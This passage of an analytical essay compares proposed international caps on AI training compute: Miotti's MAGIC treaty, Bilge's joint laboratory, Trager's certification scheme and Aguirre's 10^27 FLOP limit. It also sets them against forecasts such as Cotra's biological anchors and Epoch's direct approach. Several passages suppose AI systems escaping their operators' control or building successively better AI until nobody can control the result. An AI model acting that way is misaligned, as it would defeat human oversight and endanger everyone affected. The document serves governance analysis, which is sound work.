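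Their description of the trade-off appears to be the wrong way round. They write that if the threshold is "set too low", someone could develop AGI outside MAGIC, and if it is "set too high", the world would have to wait longer for some safe AI. But a high threshold permits more training. They make the same slip a paragraph later. Perhaps they were thinking of the strictness of the rule, which would make the sentences correct, but they use "threshold" in the ordinary sense everywhere else. Their intention is clear enough from the context, but anyone who took the sentences literally would conclude that fear of AGI is a reason to raise the number.

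Miotti's revised version of the paper, dated 30 September 2025 with him as sole author, keeps the cap, the reasons for it and both of these sentences. By then about a dozen companies had built models with at least ten times that much compute.

Miotti and Wasil call 10^24 a starting point and leave the final decision to MAGIC. Miotti may now favor higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, lists him as proposing a ban above 10^27 FLOP and regulation above 10^25. These thresholds are a thousand and ten thousand times those in his 2023 draft, respectively, and presumably come from a newer proposal.

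### Bilge's treaty: a joint laboratory with a ceiling

Miotti took some of his provisions from the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a blueprint that Tolga Bilge published earlier in 2023. Scholefield and colleagues describe its two limits. Above 10^23 FLOP, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models. The laboratory would also work on the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, not even the laboratory could develop models.

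For companies this is ten times stricter than Miotti's cap. It would forbid them to repeat the training of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

The joint laboratory could train models across a 250-fold range of compute, up to about a fifth above Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Scholefield and colleagues do not report Bilge's reasoning for either limit. The upper one was probably based on GPT-4, the most capable model of the day, with a little room to spare. This is a guess from the number alone, but 2.5 × 10^25 would otherwise be an odd choice. The 10^23 limit has no such obvious source. It might have been set a couple of hundred times below GPT-4, or chosen as a round number somewhat below GPT-3.

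Anchoring the upper limit to GPT-4 makes more sense for Bilge than for PauseAI, though it still has the general weakness of anchoring. Bilge's limit applies to a single supervised laboratory, which would build models of a size that companies had already built without catastrophe.

### Trager's trigger and a letter with no number

The figure of 10^24 FLOP also appears in an academic paper, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), where it is used for a different purpose. *International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries for their oversight of AI, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries supervise air safety. Certified countries could refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised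 chips.

Scholefield and colleagues list Trager's 10^24 FLOP among the levels that would trigger regulation. A company in a certified country could still train a model with 10^25 FLOP if it met the standards.

Scholefield and colleagues list Miotti at 10^21 FLOP, Bilge at 10^23 and PauseAI at 10^25 alongside Trager, although Miotti's figure is a trigger and Bilge's is a ban for everyone except one laboratory. A reader who takes all these figures as caps would think Miotti a thousand times stricter than he is and Trager a supporter of prohibition.

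An open letter from another group of campaigners calls for an international AI treaty with global limits on the compute used to train any model and a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve, but it doesn't specify where the limits should start. The letter calls these limits "thresholds" without defining the term, though a limit meant to stop capabilities from escalating is most naturally read as a cap. It also asks for a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, shared access to models that stay within safe limits, and a commission to monitor compliance.

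A letter that calls for a falling limit without giving a number is easier to sign, because people who prefer 10^23 FLOP and people who prefer 10^26 can both support it. But the starting level still has to be chosen, since a limit that falls tenfold from 10^26 is still higher than one that stays at 10^24. A framework convention that Cass-Beggs and others proposed in 2024 also gives no number. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it would reserve development above a "tolerable" risk for a joint laboratory and forbid development above an "unacceptable" one, with both levels defined qualitatively. Someone would then have to judge the risk of a model that doesn't exist yet.

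| Proposal | Level | Rule above it | Compared with GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft treaty | 10^21 FLOP | States regulate | 1/21,000 |
| Miotti's draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may develop, possess or use | 1/21 |
| *Taking control* | 10^24 FLOP | Only MAGIC may train | 1/21 |
| Bilge's treaty | 10^23 FLOP | Only the joint laboratory may train | 1/210 |
| Bilge's treaty | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Nobody may train | 1.2 times |
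| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Standards and licences apply | 1/21 |
| Open letter | None | Limits that fall over time | Not applicable |

### Can one laboratory be exempt?

A reader who commented on Miotti's draft treaty argued that exempting MAGIC would be a very bad idea. The case for a cap rests on the belief that nobody knows how to build AGI safely. If that is true, it applies to an international consortium as much as to a company or an army, and no amount of physical security will contain an AI that has escaped its operators' control.

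This creates a dilemma about the level of the cap. If governments set it so low that everyone can be sure a somewhat larger model would be harmless, states will want to exceed it for projects they consider vital, and it will be hard to tell them why they shouldn't. If governments set it high enough that a larger model might be dangerous, then it is dangerous for MAGIC to build one too. The commenter added that people can accept a limit that applies to everyone but not one that exempts a favoured group.

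Hausenloy and colleagues wrote before this objection was raised, but their paper contains the start of a reply to both sides of it. To reduce the temptation to exceed a low cap, they propose that MAGIC do the tempting work itself and share the benefits with every member state, starting with narrow scientific systems, for instance in medicine. This would help if a state wants a cure for cancer, but much less if it wants an AI for its own army. Miotti's draft treaty also lets any state withdraw on six months' notice if it thinks its supreme interests are at stake.

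Advocates answer the concern about the danger to MAGIC by describing how it would work. The laboratory would start with models roughly as capable as GPT-4 and try to make provably safe versions before moving slowly to more capable ones. If it couldn't prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Companies in a race cannot easily stop, because a competitor will overtake them, but MAGIC would have no competitors. The same training run could therefore be less risky if MAGIC did it, and the commenter is wrong to treat who builds the model as irrelevant.

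The reply depends on the word "provably". Miotti and Wasil admit that AI experts do not know how to show that an advanced system is safe. If MAGIC kept to its rule, it might never get past GPT-4's level. The exemption would then be fairly harmless, but it would not produce the controlled AGI that is supposed to justify it. If MAGIC relaxed the rule and went ahead on good but incomplete evidence, the commenter's objection would apply in full. The second outcome seems more worrying, because the tests are weak and a well-funded laboratory with a mandate to make progress would be under pressure to judge its evidence good enough.

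MAGIC's own research could also make the cap less safe. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a laboratory looking for safer designs might find ways to get the same ability from a smaller model. If those methods leaked, companies could apply them to the largest models they were allowed to train, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit more dangerous systems than before. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with member states.

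Miotti's treaty text omits MAGIC but faces the same difficulty. It commits states to negotiate an international agency that would research highly powerful AI and could lift the 10^24 limit once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI. The agency would have to gather that evidence without building anything above the limit, unless it too were exempt. Bilge's ceiling handles the safety half of the dilemma better because it keeps the joint laboratory's models near a size that the world already knows, but the laboratory would learn nothing about larger ones.

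A later draft treaty, published on the companion website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, exempts certain activities instead of a laboratory. Its Article IV would let the executive council of an international agency authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP by a two-thirds vote. The exceptions would be for fields such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, and the agency's director-general would have to deem them safe. This would let states lawfully pursue some of the projects that would otherwise tempt them to exceed a low cap. It would also require someone to decide that a model above the limit is safe before it is trained.

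## Estimating how much compute a dangerous system needs: the biological anchors report and its successors

Miotti, Wasil and their colleagues set their limits without estimating how much compute a dangerous system would need. Forecasters had already tried to estimate a closely related quantity, the compute needed to train an AI that would transform the economy, in order to predict when that would happen. A drafter can use the compute estimate without the predicted date and set a cap somewhere below it.

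### From the speed of a brain to the cost of training one

The earliest estimate in this line, which Miotti and Wasil cite, comes from Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that did some of the same work, such as detecting edges and motion. He judged that matching a retina took about a billion instructions per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times larger, so he estimated that matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second.

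But a computer as fast as a brain still needs a program, and in modern AI most of the expense is in finding one through training. According to *Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander's review of the dispute over such estimates, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that Moravec had ignored the training phase.

If growing up counts as training and takes 10^9 seconds (about 32 years), a brain running at the speed Moravec estimated does 10^23 operations in that time. But evolution also helped to produce the adult brain, and including the operations of all the nervous systems that existed along the way gives a vastly larger total.

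### Cotra's six anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the methods of 2020. In her framework, a model is transformative if its copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, worked through several answers and gave each a probability. When she circulated the draft, she warned that its estimates were "very much in flux".

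For the lifetime anchor, Cotra put the brain's speed at 10^15 FLOP/s, which comes to 10^24 FLOP over 32 years of growing up. She thought this was much too low for AI, because models learn more slowly than people. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, practised for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Artificial things also tend to cost thousands of times more to make than their natural counterparts. She raised the figure a thousandfold, to 10^27 FLOP, and called the size of the adjustment somewhat arbitrary.

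**Evolution.** Animals have had neurons for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm, running at 10^4 FLOP/s, with 10^21 of them alive at any time:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

**Neural networks.** Three more anchors use the brain only to guess the size of the model, and then estimate its training from what researchers know about neural networks:

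training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

A subjective second is the time a model needs to process what a person takes in during one second, which is three or four words for a reader. Cotra assumed that the model would use 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain, and have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The number of training examples grows with the number of parameters.

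The length of an example is what separates the three anchors. Cotra calls it the effective horizon length, and it is roughly how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word it is about a second. For learning a new profession it might be a year. Suppose the model needs one example per parameter and each lasts 32 seconds:

10^16 × 32 × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 10^32 FLOP

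If each training example lasts 8.8 hours, the total is about 10^35 FLOP, and if each lasts a year, it is about 10^38. Cotra's own medians, which allow for uncertainty in how data needs grow with model size, are close to these figures. She named the length of each example, or horizon, as her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from a second to several years was plausible.

The genome anchor starts from the fact that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information, yet codes for a brain with far more connections than that. A model may therefore need only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters that matter, each requiring a training example that lasts years, for a total of about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra doubted this estimate because mice have genomes of the same size. If genome size determined the compute needed, training a model to learn new video games as a mouse-sized brain might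 would have cost only about $2 million, and nobody had managed it.

Cotra then checked her distributions against existing models. DeepMind had used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, at a cost of around $1 million, and the model was not transformative. Companies could easily have spent more if they had expected a transformative model. Cotra therefore gave levels below 10^23 FLOP a probability of zero, applied a discount between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP that shrank as compute rose, and did not discount levels above that. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 10^28 FLOP.

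| Anchor | Median compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (hours to years) | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | Not estimated | 10% |

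Cotra combined this mixture with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress to estimate when transformative AI might arrive. Epoch AI summarises her results as a 10 per cent chance by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052.

### Reading a cap off the distribution

A drafter who uses the mixture has to decide how much risk to accept. Setting the cap at the 5th percentile means accepting a 5 per cent chance that the permitted compute is enough to train a transformative model.

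The figures below roughly reconstruct the combined curve from Cotra's medians, weights and cut-offs. They treat each anchor as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of three to five powers of ten, chosen so that her discount for low levels removes about the share of probability she reports. The two lower percentiles could be wrong by a factor of ten.

| Chance that the cap is too high | Cap, with 2020 methods | Time on 100,000 H100s at full speed |
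|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10^25 FLOP | 28 hours |
| 5% | About 10^27 FLOP | 116 days |
| 50% | About 10^35 FLOP | 32 million years |

A cap set where the risk of producing a dangerous system is 50 per cent would be ten billion times higher than one set where the risk is 1 per cent. At MIRI's rate of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, a training run at the higher cap would cost roughly a thousand times the world's annual output, so no treaty would be needed to prevent it.

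All the proposed caps between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP fall at or below the 5th percentile of Cotra's distribution, so on her estimates campaigners are arguing over risks of between nearly zero and one in twenty. That difference matters a great deal if the outcome is human extinction. But her curve is least reliable in this region. Without her discount for low compute levels, the 1st percentile drops from about 10^25 to about 10^22 FLOP, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3, while the median hardly moves.

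The low end of the curve therefore depends mostly on Cotra's argument that companies would already have built a transformative model if it took little compute. This anchors the estimate to AlphaStar, much as other methods anchor a cap to GPT-4. Estimating the danger level was supposed to avoid relying on existing models, but a cautious drafter who uses the low end of the curve still relies on one.

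A system can also be dangerous without being transformative. A model could help an amateur make a biological weapon without doing much for the economy, and it might need far less compute than a transformative one. Someone drafting a cap to prevent this would need a separate distribution for the compute that ability requires, with its own low end.

### What the critics and the next six years showed

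Yudkowsky argued against the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He distrusted the anchors and expected new methods of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He reluctantly offered a comparison with biology, placing the compute needed for training somewhere between the amounts used by a human childhood and by evolution. On Cotra's unadjusted figures, that range is 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP.

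Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set limits on when AI might arrive, and thought AI could arrive much sooner than the method implied. On his blog, Cold Takes, he also wrote that the method's complexity made it less reliable, but he considered it the best available.

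That defence is fair for forecasting. If something close to evolution's compute would almost certainly be enough, and the world will be able to afford an equivalent amount within a few decades, then transformative AI is unlikely to be centuries away. But someone drafting a cap needs to know the smallest amount of compute that could produce a dangerous system, and the evolution estimate gives only an upper bound on that amount. If 10^41 FLOP is enough, the cap should be lower than that, and no one has proposed a higher one.

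Scott Alexander returned to the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He concluded that Cotra had been right about most of what her critics challenged. Progress since 2020 had come largely from more compute, and the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. But her median date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, and most current estimates fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Yudkowsky had been right that her date was too late, though not for the reason he stressed.

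The error came mainly from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better methods would make each FLOP about 1.3 times as effective each year, but Epoch AI later measured a factor of 3. Together with faster growth in compute, this made effective compute grow by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she expected. Her main evidence was a study of six image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Researchers later found that methods improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and image recognition at 2012 standards is an easy task.

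In 2025, the analyst John Crox examined a model by Tom Davidson that succeeded Cotra's. Using Epoch's measured growth rates moved the model's median date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

The same mistake would ruin a cap. Suppose governments had adopted the 5th percentile, 10^27 FLOP, in 2020 and lowered it each year to keep pace with better methods:

at 1.3 times a year: 10^27 ÷ 1.3^6 ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026

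at 3 times a year: 10^27 ÷ 3^6 ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026

If they had used Cotra's rate, their cap would have been about 150 times too high by 2026 for the risk they meant to accept.

Evidence since 2020, by contrast, raises the estimates. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, on Epoch's estimate, and released it in early 2025. Five years of threefold annual progress make that equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods. On the reconstructed curve, that amount had a 9 per cent chance of being enough to transform the economy, which GPT-4.5 did not do. Removing the probability up to that level and rescaling the rest, a cruder version of what Cotra did with AlphaStar, puts the new 1st percentile at about 10^26 FLOP with 2025 methods, less than twice GPT-4.5's compute. The 5th percentile is about twelve times GPT-4.5's compute.

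Cotra's curve is so wide that any single doubling of compute has only a small chance of reaching the danger level. A drafter who accepts a 1 per cent risk and updates the curve in this way will always set the cap slightly above the largest run so far. The cap therefore keeps rising, as it does when campaigners keep updating an anchor, and the drafter accepts another 1 per cent risk with each revision.

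### From loss to text that passes as human

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), forecasters at Epoch, tried to use scaling laws instead of biology to estimate how much compute a model would need before a trained expert could not tell a long stretch of its work from a person's. They called this the direct approach.

It relies on a fact about loss. Part of a language model's loss is irreducible, because human writing is not perfectly predictable and even a perfect model would sometimes guess the next word wrongly. The rest is the gap between the model's predictions and the real patterns of human text. A judge reading the model's output can use that gap to detect the machine, and the evidence builds up by the same average amount with each token. So for a perfect judge:

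tokens needed to detect the machine ≈ ln(odds the judge requires) ÷ reducible loss per token

If the judge wants to be sure at ten-to-one odds, the numerator is ln 10, or about 2.3. The denominator, the reducible loss, comes from a scaling law. The best-known one, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 for a model called Chinchilla, gives a reducible loss of about 0.155 at 10^25 FLOP if the developer balances model size and data well. Dividing 2.3 by 0.155 shows that the judge would need about 15 tokens. Each tenfold increase in compute divides the loss by about 1.4.

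Human judges are imperfect, so the calculation must also include a factor for how much more text a person needs than a perfect judge would. The last column uses a factor of 50 for an expert, purely for illustration.

| Training compute | Reducible loss per token | Perfect judge needs | Expert needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.155 | 15 tokens | 700 tokens |
| 10^30 FLOP | 0.027 | 87 tokens | 4,300 tokens |
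| 10^35 FLOP | 0.0045 | 510 tokens | 25,000 tokens |

A scientific paper might run to 10,000 tokens. If an expert cannot tell a model's papers of that length from a scientist's, the model can presumably do the parts of a scientist's work that go into writing them. On these assumptions, training such a model would take between 10^32 and 10^33 FLOP. Reasoning of this kind has led to a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a hard upper limit of about 10^40 FLOP.

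These figures depend heavily on the length of the text and how much text the expert needs, and nobody knows either precisely. Because loss falls so slowly as compute increases, a tenfold change in either one changes the compute estimate by a factor of about three million.

The direct approach partly answers the complaint that loss is not the same as ability. MIRI mentions it as one way to connect the two, since being indistinguishable from a competent person has an obvious practical meaning and a loss of 0.027 does not. It still relies on scaling laws, so it shares their assumption of fixed algorithms and data. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, stresses that the result is a conditional forecast of an upper bound, which holds only if the scaling laws continue.

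The direct approach has the same problem as Cotra's report because it also gives an upper bound. Copying a person's writing for 10,000 tokens without a mistake is harder than most of the things people fear from AI. A model that writes working malware in an obviously mechanical style would fail the test and still be dangerous. Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at a task without making its text more human. A dangerous system could therefore need far less than 10^30 FLOP, and the direct approach doesn't estimate how much less.

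Epoch AI later combined these compute estimates with investment, chip prices and algorithmic progress in an interactive forecast of dates. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, which Epoch AI published in 2023, put the chance of transformative AI before 2043 at 47 per cent. That still looks reasonable in late 2026, though perhaps slow. A reasonable date doesn't show that the compute estimate was right, because overestimating the compute required and underestimating the growth in effective compute are errors that can cancel out.

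### Benchmark scores and task lengths

A forecaster can plot existing models' benchmark scores against their training compute and extend the curve, rather than trying to interpret loss. MIRI cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025) as evidence that benchmark performance correlates closely with FLOP.

To see how such a fit would produce a cap, suppose models trained with 10^24 FLOP solve 20 per cent of the problems in a test of hacking skill, and models trained with 10^25 solve 50 per cent. Scores cannot pass 100 per cent, so forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve, in which each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Here the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four. The curve gives odds of 4:1, or 80 per cent, at 10^26 FLOP and 16:1, or 94 per cent, at 10^27. A government willing to tolerate a score of at most 80 per cent would set the cap at 10^26.

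These fits are much more precise than estimates based on brains. When Epoch AI used similar curves to infer a model's compute from its scores, the estimates were off by a factor of about two on average. If drafters could estimate the danger level that precisely, they would need little safety margin.

The curves predict test scores precisely, but someone still has to decide which score indicates danger. Newer models also tend to use both more compute and better methods, so a simple curve overstates the effect of compute by including gains from the methods. A company could then reach the dangerous score with less compute than the curve suggests. Epoch's error estimates are for models similar to those already on the curve, but a cap concerns models beyond that range, where nobody has checked the fit.

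Task length may be closer to what matters. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In May 2026 it put one model at 16 hours or more. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, has guessed that AI would begin to seriously speed up its own development once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. If task length rose predictably with training compute, a drafter could estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a model that handles tasks of several weeks.

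However, METR plots task length against models' release dates, so the trend reflects training compute together with everything else that improved over the same period. Alexander also dates an acceleration in METR's figures to about 2024, when companies began using much more compute to generate models' answers. Training compute therefore explains only part of the increase in task length.

If anything, METR's results make Cotra's lower-compute anchors more likely. Her short-horizon anchor assumes that a model can learn mostly from very short examples, such as predicting the next word, and then apply what it learned to longer work. Companies have spent much of their training compute on such examples, and the resulting models can now finish some tasks that take a person hours. A drafter should therefore give more weight to the low end of her distribution than she did in 2020. Alexander takes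 METR's results to rule out her shortest horizon, since models can already do tasks that take people seconds and have not become AGI, but this seems to confuse the length of a task with the length of a training example.

### Why the caps did not come from the forecasts

No cap proposal published between 2023 and 2026 appears to have based its number on one of these distributions. Miotti and Wasil's 10^24 FLOP happens to equal Cotra's unadjusted figure for a human lifetime, but they do not derive it that way. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute does support his limit of 10^27 by comparing training with the brain's computation. MIRI, whose limit is 10^24, says nobody knows what level is dangerous.

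Campaigners may have practical reasons to avoid the forecasts. The medians range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, and an opponent could quote them to make a cap of 10^24 look absurd. The case for a low cap rests on the few per cent of probability at the low end of the distribution, which is harder to explain in a campaign than a comparison with ChatGPT. But a drafter who used one of these distributions would have to state the chance of failure the treaty would allow, which the 2023 treaty drafts don't do.

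## Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP: a limit above existing models

When Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, first called for a cap, he compared a training run with the brain's computation, which pointed to about 10^25 FLOP. He now proposes a limit of 10^27, a hundred times higher and, by his account, above the training compute of any model that existed when he published it in 2025. He raised the number as he revised and expanded one essay, and he justified the final figure in a single footnote.

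### How the number grew

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), Aguirre argued against building AI that beats people at cognitive work in general. The gate in the title separates AI that competes with typical people from AI that surpasses the best experts. He wanted governments to keep it closed by limiting both the compute used to train a neural network and how fast the trained network runs.

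Aguirre first wrote the limits as N yottaFLOP and M petaFLOP/s, without setting values for N and M. (A yottaFLOP is 10^24 FLOP, and a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s.) He gave example values only to show that owners of gaming computers had little to fear. He calculated that the best consumer graphics card of the time would need about a thousand years to reach a training limit of 10^25 FLOP. The first version mentioned only that the international agency in charge could raise the limit. In an early 2024 revision, he added that the agency could also lower it to offset better algorithms.

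Later in 2024, Aguirre replaced the letters with 10^26 FLOP and 10^16 FLOP/s. He called these limits one example among many, chosen for simplicity and economy rather than political expediency. He raised the figures in his 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*.

| Version | Training limit | Speed limit | Registration or reporting starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and early 2024 | N (10^25 FLOP in an illustration) | M (10^16 FLOP/s in an illustration) | A hundredth of N |
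| Later in 2024 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP |
| 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |

Aguirre doesn't explain why the training limit rose tenfold in the last step, or why the speed limit rose ten-thousandfold. The change to the speed limit is easier to explain. The old limit of 10^16 FLOP/s is the speed of ten H100s, or about one server. By the leaked figures Aguirre cites, OpenAI needed around 128 A100 chips to run GPT-4 at a satisfactory speed, which together peak at about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The old limit would have forced OpenAI to slow down a product it was already selling.

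Companies had also begun to sell reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so use far more compute. Aguirre estimates in the 2025 essay that o3, an OpenAI model of this kind, probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI. A competent person solves one in 10 to 100 seconds, so o3 would need roughly 10^20 FLOP/s to keep pace, the same figure as the new speed limit. He may have taken the limit from this estimate, though he doesn't connect the two.

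### The case for stopping at 10^25

*Close the Gates* argues more fully for the level of the cap than the essay that followed it. Aguirre started from GPT-4, whose training compute Epoch AI had estimated at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 matched or exceeded typical people on a wide range of text-based tests, so about 10^25 FLOP was evidently enough to produce what he called human-competitive AI. He thought that amount might mark the boundary between human-competitive and superhuman ability.

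The brain comparison was a second route to the same figure. Rough estimates put the brain's computing speed at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, which is also about what GPT-4 needed to produce text at the speed of human thought. Taking the upper end over 30 years of learning gives:

10^16 FLOP/s × (9.5 × 10^8 seconds) ≈ 10^25 FLOP

The lower end gives 10^24, Cotra's unadjusted figure for a human lifetime, so the agreement with GPT-4 depends partly on which end of the range is used. Aguirre also noted that 10^24 is the number of uranium atoms in a kilogram, a vivid comparison but not evidence about AI.

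He then asked how much another factor of ten would matter. Humans have about ten times as many neurons as bears, and he suggested that a tenfold difference in training could be the difference between a 3-year-old and a 30-year-old. He offered both as loose analogies, and the first has more to do with a model's size than its training. But he still concluded from them that scaling much beyond the systems of 2024 would soon lead into unknown territory.

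On this reasoning a cap of 10^27 FLOP is very high, because it allows two more tenfold increases beyond the level at which Aguirre thought AI had caught up with typical people. If GPT-4 corresponds to a 30-year-old whose brain runs at 10^16 FLOP/s, the largest model allowed under the cap corresponds to someone who has been learning for about 3,200 years. Aguirre wrote in 2024 that the point of no return might be the next generation of AI or the one after. If a generation means a tenfold increase in compute, his later cap permits both.

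The analogies may be wrong. A person who had studied for 300 years would probably not be as far ahead of a 30-year-old as the 30-year-old is of a toddler. GPT-4.5, trained with about three times GPT-4's compute, was not superhuman. By 2025 Aguirre was describing 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP as the ordinary range for leading models. A reader could reasonably take his higher cap as an admission that the danger level was higher than he had thought, though he doesn't argue this himself. He dropped the brain comparison from his case for the number and gave no new estimate of the danger level.

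His other reason for stopping early, which doesn't depend on the analogies, was that nobody knew how far AI could advance before people lost control of it, and the race would get harder to interrupt as the systems became more powerful. He wrote that a company that had built a powerful system at great expense would be under enormous pressure to use it, and that others would try to steal it. Aguirre kept this argument in 2025 and called it a precautionary principle. It counts against any cap that lets companies build several generations of larger models first.

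### The 2025 proposal

The current limits come from "How to not build AGI", the eighth chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. Governments would forbid any AI output that took more than 10^27 FLOP in total to produce and any system that runs faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Developers would have to report the compute of every model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. A cluster of 1,000 H100s runs at 10^18 FLOP/s and performs 10^25 FLOP in 116 days, which matches the two reporting levels. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for the same time matches the two caps.

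In a footnote, Aguirre says that 10^27 FLOP is more compute than any AI system so far was trained with, and that a larger or smaller number might be justified once people better understand how ability scales with compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used about a sixteenth of that amount. Aguirre also anchors his cap to existing models, but he sets it above them instead of below, so nobody has to give up an existing model.

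Aguirre is much more careful about what to count. In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, he includes every computation whose result could have changed the output: preparing the data, training and fine-tuning the model, training any larger model that supplied it with material, and producing the answer itself. This partly answers Tan's objection about compute used when a model runs. Under his rule, a company that trains a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP has only 10^26 left for any one answer. The other caps on training compute have no such limit. Aguirre also counts in 16-bit operations and wants conversion factors for other formats, details missing from Miotti's draft treaty.

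Aguirre exempts trial models that a developer discards "on the basis of human judgment". A company could therefore train a hundred models with 10^26 FLOP each, let an engineer pick the best, and report 10^26 FLOP after using 10^28. If a program had made the choice, all hundred runs would presumably count, because changing any of them could have changed which model it picked.

Internet text is another problem, because much of it now comes from AI models. Aguirre wants inspectors to assume a connection unless there is a clear reason to rule one out, and to stop tracing where a person has significantly changed the material. Suppose a training set includes unedited output from all 33 models that Epoch had identified above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Under a literal reading of the rule, at least 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of the cap, would count against the developer before training began. A workable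 standard would need an exception for this, and Aguirre leaves the details to standards bodies.

### What the speed limit adds

A model that stays under the training cap can still be run very fast or in many copies. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre argued that this alone could take AI from expert level to far beyond it, because many capable systems working in parallel would share what they learn much more efficiently than people do. People also cannot supervise a system that works far faster than they can follow. The earlier essay's limit of 10^16 FLOP/s addressed the speed problem by holding a GPT-4-sized model to roughly human speed.

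The effect of 10^20 FLOP/s depends on how the system works. GPT-4 reportedly used 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per token, and human thought runs at about 7 tokens per second. This gives:

10^20 ÷ (5.6 × 10^14) ≈ 180,000 tokens per second ≈ 25,000 people

A model that uses compute as heavily as o3 did on its puzzles would instead run at about the speed of one person. So the limit is tight for slow, compute-heavy reasoning and very loose for ordinary text. The compute needed for a given quality of answer keeps falling, so the limit will become looser for reasoning too.

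The limit is also ambiguous for services with many users. Aguirre defines the speed as the compute behind the next output divided by the time since the last one, and says that for a steadily running model this is roughly the speed of the whole cluster. A cluster of 200,000 H100s answering unrelated questions from millions of people would break the limit at full speed, even though each conversation used only a tiny part of the cluster. He probably didn't intend that, since his concern is with connected systems. A company could comply by dividing its chips into separate clusters.

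He also proposes to enforce the limit through cluster size. AI chips can carry a built-in list of the other chips they may connect to, and keeping that list short keeps the cluster small. The chips could also require regular permission to keep computing, which a regulator or the manufacturer could withhold to stop a system. Under the rules in the appendixes, a cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, one-hundredth of the speed cap, would need such permission.

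### Which danger the cap is for

Aguirre distinguishes AI that governments must prohibit from AI that they must manage. He mainly wants to prohibit runaway superintelligence, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems until nobody can control the result. He admits that his caps might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. He also says that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to prevent AGI capable of disrupting civilisation.

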